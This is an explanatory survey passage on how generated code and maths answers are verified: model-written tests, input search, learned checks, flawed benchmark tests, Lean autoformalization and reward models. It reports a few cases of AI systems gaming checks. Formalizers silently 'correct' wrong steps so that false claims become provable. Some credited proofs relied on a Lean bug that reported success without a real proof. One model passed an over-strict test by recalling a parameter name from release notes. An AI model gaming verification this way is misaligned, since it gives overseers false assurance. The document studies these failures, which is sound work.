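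Another approach is to train a model to write better tests. In *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a program, writes tests for it, runs them and revises the program, over several rounds. During training, the system runs only those tests that a known correct solution passes, and it rewards the model for writing such tests. When the system is used on new problems, it has no known solution, so it has to treat every test as valid. The model's success rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, still rose from 36.9% with its first program to 42.4% after up to 19 rounds.

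### Selection by agreement

Comparing the candidate programs with one another can also reduce the damage from bad tests. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sampled 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem from the same model, ran every program on every test, and grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests. It scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed, and submitted a program from the top group.

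Suppose there are ten leap-year candidates, five that behave like A, three like B and two like C. Group A scores 5 × 3 = 15, group B scores 3 × 4 = 12, and group C scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the right function ranks first despite the bad test. If three behaved like A and five like B instead, the scores would be 9 and 20, and the wrong function would rank first. Like AlphaCode's grouping, the method relies on wrong programs being wrong in different ways.

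In 2022 this worked well on simple problems. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, selection raised the success rate on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%, and even ten tests per problem gave half of that gain. Grouping programs by their outputs alone, as AlphaCode does, reached 55.1%, so the model's predictions of the right outputs improved selection even though some were wrong. On CodeContests, the method raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 2.1%, with 1,000 candidates per problem. Weaker models gained more when code-davinci-002, the strongest model, wrote their tests. InCoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, reached 34.4% on MBPP with its own tests and 50.3% with code-davinci-002's.

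Two problems from Chen and colleagues show how multiplying a group's number of programs by the number of tests they pass can help or mislead. In the first, a program must check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The correct group had 61 programs and passed 218 tests, while a group that mishandled the boundary had 30 programs and passed 226. Counting tests alone would have picked the wrong group, but the correct group's product was about twice as large. In the second, a program must sort a list in ascending or descending order depending on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs summed the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three read the request correctly and passed 158. The wrong group won, 552 to 474, because it had one more program. With one of the weaker Codex models, a correct program existed but was not in the top group on 53 of 164 HumanEval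 problems, mostly because the model had misunderstood the description.

Galanti and colleagues compared the method with selection by supplied tests, using a newer model, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Each figure below is the success rate with 50 candidates. BigCodeBench tasks use common software libraries.

| Benchmark | One try | Tests written by the model | Supplied tests |
|---|---|---|---|
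| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

The model's own tests recovered most of the gain on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, but only a third of it on BigCodeBench. The BigCodeBench comparison puts the model's tests at some disadvantage. That benchmark has no separate public tests, so Galanti and colleagues split each task's tests into a visible part for selecting answers and a hidden part for grading them. Tests written by the same author probably resemble each other more than a user's few examples would resemble a hidden test suite.

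They then raised the number of candidates to 500 and looked for the cause of the failures. Some tasks, including 57% of those in LiveCodeBench, had no correct candidate. On others, a correct and an incorrect candidate passed exactly the same tests, as A, B and C would if the suite contained only the years 2024 and 2023. No rule based only on test results can distinguish such candidates, and this lowered scores by 5.4 to 18.6 points, depending on the benchmark. The remaining loss, 4.3 to 7.7 points, occurred because the selection rule did not use differences in the test results. Better tests would therefore usually help more than a better selection rule.

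### Searching for inputs that separate the candidates

A system can also run all the candidates on the same inputs and take a vote among their outputs, without using predicted outputs. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a candidate one point for each input on which its output is the most common or tied for most common, and submit the candidate with the most points.

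In the leap-year example, this rule needs only the original three functions to find the right one. All three agree on 2024 and 2023. On 1900, A and B outvote C, and on 2000, A and C outvote B. A scores 4, and B and C score 3 each. The model's error about the year 2000 no longer matters, because the system uses 2000 only as an input. The vote still fails if more than half the candidates make B's mistake.

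The result then depends on the choice of inputs. A and B give different answers for only one in 400 of the years from 1 to 4000. A random sample of 8 years has a 2% chance of including such a year, a sample of 64 has a 15% chance, and a sample of 512 has a 72% chance. Someone who reads the two functions would immediately try the year 2000.

Ma and colleagues compared random inputs with those from the benchmarks' own test suites on programming contest problems, without using the suites' expected outputs. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote 64 candidate programs per problem. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), 16 of the benchmark's inputs did much better than 64 random ones.

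They then trained a model of the same size to find useful inputs. It receives a problem and two candidates, can run code over several turns, and then writes a small program that generates one input. In the last stage of training, the reward is 1 if the two candidates give different outputs, 0 if they give the same output, and −1 if the input breaks the rules in the problem statement. The penalty matters because two correct programs may differ on an input the problem does not allow. In use, the system draws random pairs of candidates, generates one input for each pair, and holds a vote among all the candidates' outputs on every input.

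The main experiment used five benchmarks and allowed every method 512 tests or inputs per problem. These are the success rates with 64 candidates from the larger of two generators, Qwen3-235B:

| Benchmark | One try | CodeT | Vote on random inputs | Vote on searched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| OJBench | 37.1% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
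| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| CodeForces | 39.7% | 46.9% | 45.4% | 50.9% |

Searched inputs beat random inputs on every benchmark with both generators, by 0.8 to 6.3 points. But voting on random inputs gave at least half of the total gain in each of the ten comparisons, and it doesn't require a trained verifier. The largest advantages over random inputs were on CodeForces, a set of 64 problems for which Ma and colleagues generated the answer key. They also report much larger gains on the medium and hard problems of OJBench, but those figures can't be averages over the same problems as the overall result, because no mix of them would produce a gain as small as the overall 11.5 points.

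With 64 inputs per problem, the trained model raised success on OJBench from 37.1% to 47.3%. Without this training, the same model family reached 43.3%, and a model almost eight times larger reached 43.2%.

CodeT did relatively worse here than on HumanEval. With 64 candidates, it lost six of the ten comparisons with the vote on random inputs, won three and tied one. The expected outputs in model-written tests are less reliable for contest programs than for simple functions, whose outputs a model can easily predict, because predicting a contest program's output can be as hard as solving the problem.

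Other recent systems use the same idea in different ways. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) finds inputs by fuzzing, or automatically mutating inputs to exercise more of a program's behaviour. It then groups candidates whose outputs, errors and exit codes are similar, even if they don't match exactly. When two candidates pass all the same tests, *BACE* (2026) searches for an input that separates them and records the two outputs as rival tests. At least one of these tests must be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement between programs and tests to throw out bad tests. Seven of the ten leap-year functions above give the right output for 2000, which would count against the bad test.

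Searching for inputs can also expose mistakes that a trusted test suite missed. In one contest problem, each move removes two neighbouring numbers from a list and scores the difference between them, and the task is to find the highest possible total. Two candidate programs passed all the benchmark's tests but gave different answers on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, which the trained model found. One returned the correct total, 159, and the other returned 167. The incorrect program had in effect paired up numbers that could never become neighbours, a shortcut that gives the right total on many lists.

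### Checks outside code

For some tasks, a program can check an answer against the problem statement without knowing the right answer beforehand. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, a program can multiply the two numbers and compare the result with 8,051. If the model gives x = 2 as a solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a program can substitute 2 for x and check that the left side equals zero.

Such a check shows only that the answer meets the condition tested. Substituting 2 will not reveal that 3 is also a solution, so substitution can't confirm that a list of solutions is complete. In the contest problem above, a program could confirm that a sequence of removals is legal and scores 159, but that would not prove that 159 is the highest possible score.

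Word problems add the difficulty of finding the right condition. These are four checks on the ten answers to the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, where x is the answer in dollars:

| Check | 616 (three answers) | 504 (four) | 329 (two) | 176 (one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is a single number | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The units work out to dollars | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| The result fits the solution's own equation | pass | pass | pass | pass |
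| The result fits x/3.5 + 24 = 200 | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The unit check catches the answer that stopped at 176, because that is a number of gallons, not dollars. It can't catch the other wrong answers, which correctly multiply gallons by dollars per gallon but start from the wrong number of gallons. The answer 504 also passes when substituted into the equation that produced it, since 504/3.5 + 24 is 168, the incorrect total those candidates calculated. The last check picks out the right answers, but writing its equation requires working out that there were 200 gallons, which is most of the problem.

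Length and format rules are easier to check because the request states the condition in full. A program can count words, confirm that a reply has exactly three paragraphs, or confirm that a data file has the required fields. Someone still has to decide what counts as a word, and a reply can satisfy every such rule but be false or useless.

### Learning the checks from examples

Writing checks by hand for every kind of task takes time, so Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built AutoPyVerifier to automate it. The system starts with model outputs labelled right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions, each of which returns true or false for an output. The system runs each set on the labelled outputs and picks a promising one. The language model then reads some of the wrong outputs that this set accepted and the right outputs that it rejected, diagnoses the faults and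 writes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set that best predicts the labels. The final sets contain one to six functions.

The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both false positives and false negatives. GPT-4.1 wrote the labelled outputs. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the finished checks, unchanged, to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives the best result on GPT-4.1's outputs for each benchmark. ComplexFuncBench contains tasks such as booking trips through a series of software calls, and IFBench contains requests with precise rules about wording and format.

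| Benchmark | Model that wrote the checks | First set | Final set | Final set, other generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The gains look larger than they are. GPT-4.1 got 36.7% of the AIME problems right, so a verifier that rejected every answer would score exactly 38.8 if F1 is averaged over right and wrong answers. On AIME, the search therefore seems to have started from checks no better than rejecting everything. The final scores are also inflated because they were measured on the same labelled outputs that guided the search. The last column is a better guide because it uses different outputs, although they answer the same problems.

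The best set of checks the method learned for AIME compares the final answer with the reference answer, so it can't be used when the answer is unknown. It also rejects any response that contains the word "try" twelve or more times. The best set for LiveCodeBench checks that the code looks complete and defines the required function, and it uses any available sample test results. One of its functions searches for phrases such as "maybe" and "but that's too slow". These phrases may well be more common in wrong programs, but deleting them would not correct a program.

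The checks on IFBench come closer to testing the task itself. One function searches the request for a phrase of the form "between 50 and 80 words", then counts the words in the reply after removing emoji. It would miss a request for "eighty words at most", which doesn't match that pattern. The system also has a language model extract fields such as the final answer before the Python functions run, so an extraction error can produce a wrong verdict even if the code is sound.

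Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 run the finished checks on its draft before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench. One possible reason is that the model can see what to change when a check reports that a reply is ten words too long, but may not when a check fails on a long series of bookings.

### Mistakes in trusted tests

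Tests written by professional programmers also accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones, and audits of two well-known benchmarks show how often. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, each examined by at least six software engineers. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions, including cases where the problem description was partly at fault.

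In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only repairs that matched the original in certain details. In one problem, the task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type annotations when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. A problem from SymPy, an algebra library, describes one fault in a function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

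The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, so it represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a test that rejects working solutions is one reason a model might fail. The remaining 362 problems may include more such cases, but probably at a lower rate. This selection also made the audit poor at finding false accepts, because models tend to pass problems whose tests are too lenient.

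Over-strict tests also favour a model that has memorised the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter's name from the software's release notes. Kwok and colleagues measured a pass@3 of 84.4% on the benchmark, which is higher than the 83.6% of problems that remain when the 82 flawed ones are removed.

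OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so these figures leave out any flaws the filter missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a program that follows the instructions fails.

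These mistakes also affect measurements of other verifiers. If a model verifier accepts a working patch that the hidden tests reject, a study that uses those tests as its answer key will count a false accept and make the verifier look worse than it is. The opposite happens when the tests are too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found patches that passed all of the developers' tests but were wrong. In 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the main flaw the engineers named most often was that the tests check too little, compared with only 4.1% for the agents.

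## When does a formal proof vouch for an answer in words?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But the kernel has no access to the original problem, so it can't check that the formal statement means the same thing. An accepted proof therefore guarantees an answer in words only if the formal statement is a correct translation.

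Here is a Lean statement that Mrs. Lim made $616 from her milk, followed by a proof:

```lean
example : ((68 + 82 + (68 - 18) - 24) * 3.5 : ℝ) = 616 := by norm_num
```

The statement runs up to the ":=", and ℝ marks the numbers as real numbers. The norm_num after the ":=" is a Lean tactic, a procedure that builds proofs, in this case by doing arithmetic. If the last number were 504, the statement would be false and have no proof. But if the translator misreads the problem as the four wrong candidates did, and writes 18 instead of 68 − 18, the left side equals 504. The kernel then accepts a proof of the wrong answer, and the right answer has no proof.

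The guarantee also depends on the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug that let a search command report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug, which was fixed in Lean 4.20.0. A reliable system rejects proofs that contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and proofs that add new axioms, because anyone can prove a claim by assuming it.

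### From an answer to a proof

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divides answer checking into four stages. First, a program extracts the final answer from the solution. A language model, the formalizer, then writes a Lean statement that this answer solves the problem, a step called autoformalization. Next, Lean type-checks the statement to confirm that it is well formed. Finally, a prover, either a model or a list of tactics, searches for a proof.

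| Stage | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | the program picks up 176 from the working instead of 616 | the system checks the wrong answer |
| Autoformalization | the formalizer drops a condition, or writes 616 = 616 | a wrong answer may get a proof, or a right one may not |
| Type-checking | the statement uses a name that Lean's library doesn't contain | no verdict |
| Proof search | the prover runs out of time or misses the argument | no verdict |

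In the main experiment by Bourigault and colleagues, 71% of the answers dropped out before anything had tested whether they were true. The experiment put 1,403 answers to 378 problems through these stages. For 741 answers the system never got a usable Lean statement, and for another 251 the statement failed the type check. A further 271 had a well-formed statement but no proof, and only 140 had a proof. On one problem, which asked for the product of four cosines, 84% of the generated solutions gave the right answer, 1/16, but none of the Lean statements passed the type check.

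A missing proof is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, even when proof search is the only obstacle. The hypothetical proof checker from the discussion of selection accepts 30% of right candidates and 0.5% of wrong ones. If a generator is right 30% of the time, a rejection by that checker lowers the chance that a candidate is right only from 30% to 23%. To show that an answer is wrong, a system needs a proof of the statement's negation, which Lean can check in the same way.

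Passing the type check also isn't much evidence that a formal statement is faithful to the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the calculus theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) reaches a highest value. The first version is faithful. The second omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. The third replaces "there is a point x such that, for every point y" with "for every point y there is a point x". This means only that each value of the function is no higher than some value, which is true because each value is no higher than itself. All three versions pass the type check, and a prover could prove the first and the third.

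Some errors come from Lean's conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean translation of a textbook theorem that any non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity, so the translated claim is false and cannot be proved, although the theorem the textbook intended is true.

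### Twelve candies

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a mistranslation that allows several answers. The problem asks how many children share 12 candies if each gets 4, so the answer is 3. The formalizer left out the 4, and its statement required only that the answer divide 12.

| Candidate a | Faithful statement: 12 = a × 4 | Mistranslation: 12 = a × some whole number |
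|---|---|---|
| 3 | provable | provable, since 12 = 3 × 4 |
| 6 | false | provable, since 12 = 6 × 2 |
| 5 | false | false |

Candidates 1, 2, 4 and 12 would also pass. All of these proofs are valid, so the kernel should accept them.

Lin and colleagues test for bad translations by checking whether Lean accepts two answers to a problem that has only one. If it does, the formal statement must be wrong. The test can miss a bad translation, depending on which answers the system tries. For example, the right answer might be 3, but the formal statement might also accept 6. If the system tries 3 and 5, Lean accepts only 3, and the system submits the right answer despite the bad translation. If it tries 5 and 6, it submits 6, which is wrong.

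If the assumptions in a formalization contradict each other, every answer becomes provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. In one problem, 15 of a school's 360 pupils take none of three subjects. The formalizer wrote that 360 pupils take at least one subject, and also that 360 minus the number taking at least one is 15. These conditions can't both be true, and Lean accepted both 115 and 125 as the number taking physics.

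Language models that read the translations miss some of these errors. Lin and colleagues took 225 statements for which Lean had accepted two answers each and showed them to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both models rated 17 of the statements faithful, and changed their verdicts only when told about the two answers.

### How often translations change the meaning

Zhang and colleagues tested how faithfully an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search for definitions, request a draft from a specialised model and read Lean's error messages. The researchers counted a translation as faithful if it passed the type check and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. On a random sample of another system's output, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.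 Of the agent's translations, 198 passed the type check, but only 131 of those also met the score threshold. Human reviewers judged 54 of the remaining 67 to be wrong.

With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed statements, of which 9 failed the test of meaning. With Lean's error messages as its only tool, it produced 203, of which 76 failed. The messages nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but they also raised the share of well-formed statements that were unfaithful from 17% to 37%. A model that keeps revising a statement until Lean reports no errors may remove part of its meaning.

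Unfaithful translation matters most for wrong answers, because a repair can turn a wrong claim into a true one. *LeanSide* (2026) is a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found that it handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) unfaithfully. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean could not type-check a statement containing the slip, so the system's repair loop corrected the student's mistake.

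Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for such silent corrections on a larger scale in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions, had a language model alter each one to make it invalid, and gave both versions to eight formalizers. If a prover could prove the translation of an altered step, the formalizer had probably corrected the error. In one step, x satisfies 3^x = 5, and the alteration changed a correct 45 to 51. One formalizer, Kimina, made x a real number when translating the original step but a natural number when translating the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumptions contradicted each other and the false claim became provable.

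All four specialised formalizers, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, often made such corrections, and those that handled correct steps best made them most often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is training to produce provable statements. Four large general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made them less often. This error matters most when choosing among answers, because a wrong candidate that the formalizer has corrected becomes a false accept.

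Newer general models translate much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the textbook statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. About 95% of the translations passed the type check, and GPT-5.2, as the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model. Three specialised formalizers had managed only 10 to 14%, but on the stricter test with two judges. A review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations found real errors in only 4 and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. But Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of that review, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen the statements in training.

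### A rule for trusting a proof

Bourigault and colleagues asked when a system should act on a proof. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 378 problems from MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Coder, also a 7-billion-parameter model, translated the four most common answers to each problem, with four attempts per answer and one round of repairs. The prover had 20 seconds to run a fixed list of tactics on each script. The system proved at least one answer for 28% of the problems.

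One annotator then checked a sample of 45 proved statements, from which Bourigault and colleagues estimate that about 43% of all the proved statements were faithful. The sample contained three main kinds of statement. All six that carried out a real calculation were faithful, including one that supports 4,005 as the 2,003rd odd number by proving that 2 × 2003 − 1 = 4005. The trivial statements of the form X = X were unfaithful, and so were all six that proved a true side fact. For a problem whose answer is 129, for example, one proved that there is a number greater than 125 and equal to 129. The 43% is a rough estimate because the sample had so few examples of each kind.

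Unfaithful proofs still often supported right answers. When several answers had proofs, the system took the most common one. This leading proved answer was right on 86% of the problems that had a proof, but its reliability depended heavily on proved coverage, the share of the 32 solutions whose answer had a proof. The leading proved answer was right 96% of the time when proved coverage was at least 75%. When coverage was below 25%, it was right on two of the ten problems that had a proof.

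A problem about a triangle inscribed in a parabola shows how the low group goes wrong. The right answer, 16√3, appeared in 28 of the 32 solutions, but its Lean statement failed the type check. One solution gave 16, which the formalizer translated as 16 = 16, so the only answer with a proof was wrong.

To catch such cases, the rule uses a margin: the share of solutions behind the leading proved answer, minus the share behind its most common unproved rival. Here the margin is 1/32 − 28/32, or about −0.84. The system accepts a proved answer only if four conditions hold:

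- Enough of the solutions have an answer whose statement passed the type check.
- Enough of them have an answer with a proof.
- The margin is large enough.
- No two different answers have proofs.

Otherwise it abstains, or falls back on majority vote.

The rule's thresholds came from 151 problems with known answers. The aim was to accept as many answers as possible while being 95% confident that at most 15% of accepted answers were wrong. Some of the 125 threshold combinations could look good by luck, so the stricter version of the method allows each one only a 0.04% chance of a misleading result (5% divided by 125). It found no acceptable combination in any of 20 random splits of the data. In one split, the most permissive combination accepted 35 answers with only one error, but the sample was too small to guarantee an error rate below 26%. A looser version, which picks the thresholds on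 separate problems and then tests them once, succeeded in 12 of the 20 splits. It accepted answers to about 21% of the problems, and 93% of those answers were right.

An 8-billion-parameter formalizer from the Goedel-Prover-V2 project raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. With this formalizer, the strict version succeeded in 17 of 20 splits. It accepted answers to about 48% of the problems, and 98% of those answers were right. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same project produced proofs for only 64% of the problems. Its statements passed the type check about as often, but the fixed tactics could prove fewer of them.

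The extra proofs were no more reliable on average, since the leading proved answer was still right 86% of the time. Bourigault and colleagues did not separately audit the faithfulness of these proofs. Cornish and colleagues found that a Goedel formalizer was the most prone to silent correction on the three hardest of their four datasets.

Majority vote alone was right on 91% of the test problems, and letting proofs override the vote lowered that to 89%. Another rule used no proofs and accepted an answer only when enough of the solutions agreed. It accepted answers to 89% of the problems, and 97% of those answers were right. Much of the 96% accuracy at high proved coverage probably comes from the same agreement, because proved coverage is high only when most of the solutions give an answer that has a proof. In the main experiment, using Lean added work and did not improve the choice of answers.

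### Reusing one translation

Proving each answer separately takes a lot of computation. *FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes an early system that did this for eight candidate answers per problem. On MATH-500, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 33.8% with majority vote to 36.4%. With a stronger generator and a reward model, adding proofs raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.8%. The largest relative gain the paper reports over a reward model, 8.33%, comes from one extra problem out of 40. Generating the answers and proofs took about an hour on one GPU, and checking the proofs took about ten hours on a machine with 100 processor cores.

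The formal statements for different answers to the same problem are nearly identical, so a system can reuse one for the others. In *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, Feng and Shi (2026) translate a generator's answers in order of its confidence until one passes the type check, then edit the other answers into that statement. If the answer appears word for word in the statement, they can simply replace it. Otherwise, a trained model writes a short function that converts, for example, 2√13 into Lean's "2 * Real.sqrt 13". With eight candidates, this took 1.2 to 1.7 formalizer calls per problem instead of eight.

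In Feng and Shi's main results, the system submits the generator's highest-ranked answer whose statement passes the type check, without requiring a proof. Editing improved accuracy over translating each answer separately in all twelve combinations of generator and benchmark, by 0.7 to 23.3 points. The improvement probably comes from losing fewer right answers, since a type check can't distinguish 3 from 5 in the candy problem. Statements of right answers passed the type check 96 to 100% of the time with editing and 67 to 88% without. When Feng and Shi required a proof, with one attempt per statement, accuracy was only 4 to 31%, and about 7% of wrong candidates got a proof. In a copy of Yao and colleagues' system, editing cut formalizer calls on MATH-500 from 4,000 to 689, and accuracy hardly changed, from 88.2% to 88.6%.

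Lin and colleagues also reuse proofs across candidate answers. They leave a blank for the answer in the statement and give the statement to a prover along with all the candidates. In one call, the prover writes a proof and lists the answers for which it should work. It can also propose its own answer, but only if all the candidates are whole numbers or decimals, and the new answer must be one too. Without that limit, a prover asked to find every x with x² = 4 could answer "the set of x with x² = 4", which Lean would accept even though it only restates the problem.

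They tested the method on 630 problems from MATH-500, AMC 2023 and three years of the AIME, with eight solutions per problem. If Lean accepted a proof within eight attempts, the system submitted the proved answer, and otherwise it used the majority vote. The ranges cover provers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

| Generator | Majority vote | Separate proofs, then vote | Joint proof, then vote |
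|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.9% | 55.6–56.7% | 59.5–59.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.4% | 69.8–70.2% | 70.3–70.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.8% | 81.1–81.3% | 81.4–81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.1% | 94.3–94.4% | 94.6–94.7% |

For the strongest generator, the gain over majority vote is three or four problems out of 630. Lean accepted the right answer on fewer than half the problems, and on most of those the generator's solutions already agreed.

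Part of the seven-point gain for the weakest generator came from the prover working out answers itself rather than selecting among the generator's solutions. On a third of the problems, none of the generator's eight solutions was right, so any gain there could not have come from selection. In another test, the smaller prover received statements with the answer left blank and no candidates, and it found an answer that Lean accepted for 26% of them. Separate proofs, which could be used only to choose among the existing candidates, recovered 20 to 28% of what a perfect selector would have gained over the vote.

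The joint method's savings in compute are clearer than its gains in accuracy. It needed 16,400 tokens of prover output per problem to prove as many right answers as the separate method did with 104,700. Lean's checking time fell by 55%. These figures exclude the compute used to train the prover and run the formalizer.

### Why the two pictures differ

Across the provers, only 0.7 to 1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted in Lin and colleagues' experiment were wrong. That is hard to square at first with Bourigault and colleagues' finding that fewer than half the proofs were faithful. But the two figures measure different things. A mistranslated statement can still support the right answer, as the candy statement does when the only candidates are 3 and 5. The comparable figure from the earlier study is the 14% of leading proved answers that were wrong, which still leaves a large difference.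 The setups were also far apart:

| | May 2026 study | October 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Formalizer | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model |
| Translation | separate for each answer | one statement shared by all answers |
| Prover | fixed list of tactics | models trained to write Lean proofs |
| Problems | 378 from MATH-500 | 630, including harder competitions |
| Wrong among proved answers | 14% | 0.7–1.2% |

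The formalizer is probably the main reason. Lin and colleagues' test, which checks whether a formal statement accepts two answers, flagged 4.5 to 6.5% of the statements written by three smaller formalizers, but only 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements. The two tests used different numbers of attempts, and both miss any bad statement that accepts only one of the answers tried, so the true rates are higher. Using one statement for all the answers may also help. A formalizer that translates each answer separately can write 16 = 16 for one answer and a sensible statement for the next, whereas a shared statement that is too loose tends to accept several answers, which makes the error easier to detect.

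No experiment has varied these factors one at a time between the two setups. Switching to the Goedel formalizer does show that more proofs alone are not enough, because it nearly tripled the share of problems with a proof but left the leading proved answer just as likely to be wrong.

### Statements fixed in advance

Most of these difficulties disappear when the formal statement comes first. In ordinary theorem proving, the prover receives a statement that it may not change. People can check the definitions and conditions once. After that, any proof the kernel accepts counts, however long or strange. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the kernel's acceptance is then a strong sign of success.

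Someone has to check that the formal statement matches the problem in words. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems, and found nearly 400 defects that Lean could confirm, such as statements with a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. A person has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem to find other defects. For example, one problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean statement leaves out the equality cases.

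A formal proof can settle whether two formal statements are equivalent, because neither has to be translated from words first. Zhang and colleagues report nine cases in which GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, gave different grades to two formal translations of the same textbook statement, one by GPT-6 Astra and one by Claude Opus 5.5. Proofs checked in Lean showed that the two translations were equivalent in all nine cases, so the different grades had no basis in the mathematical content. But equivalent translations can share the same mistake, so a person still has to compare one of them with the textbook.

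## How do learned reward models and generative verifiers judge an answer?

Unlike a proof checker, a learned reward model or a generative verifier can judge an answer in ordinary language, without a formal translation.

### From labelled answers to a score

A learned reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which developers train to predict whether a solution is labelled right or wrong, as Cobbe and colleagues did. For a problem x and a solution y, the model produces a raw score z(x, y), which can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts it into a score r between 0 and 1. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give the usual classification loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

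$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log r(x, y^+)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - r(x, y^-)\right)\right]$$

Here y⁺ is a correct solution, y⁻ is a wrong one, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data. For Mrs. Lim's problem, the solution ending in 504 is wrong. It adds 2.30 to the loss if the model scores it 0.9, but only 0.11 if the model scores it 0.1.

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the mix of right and wrong solutions is the same as in training. Zhang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each. If a generator is right only 30% of the time, a score of 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated model trained this way means a 63% chance of being right.

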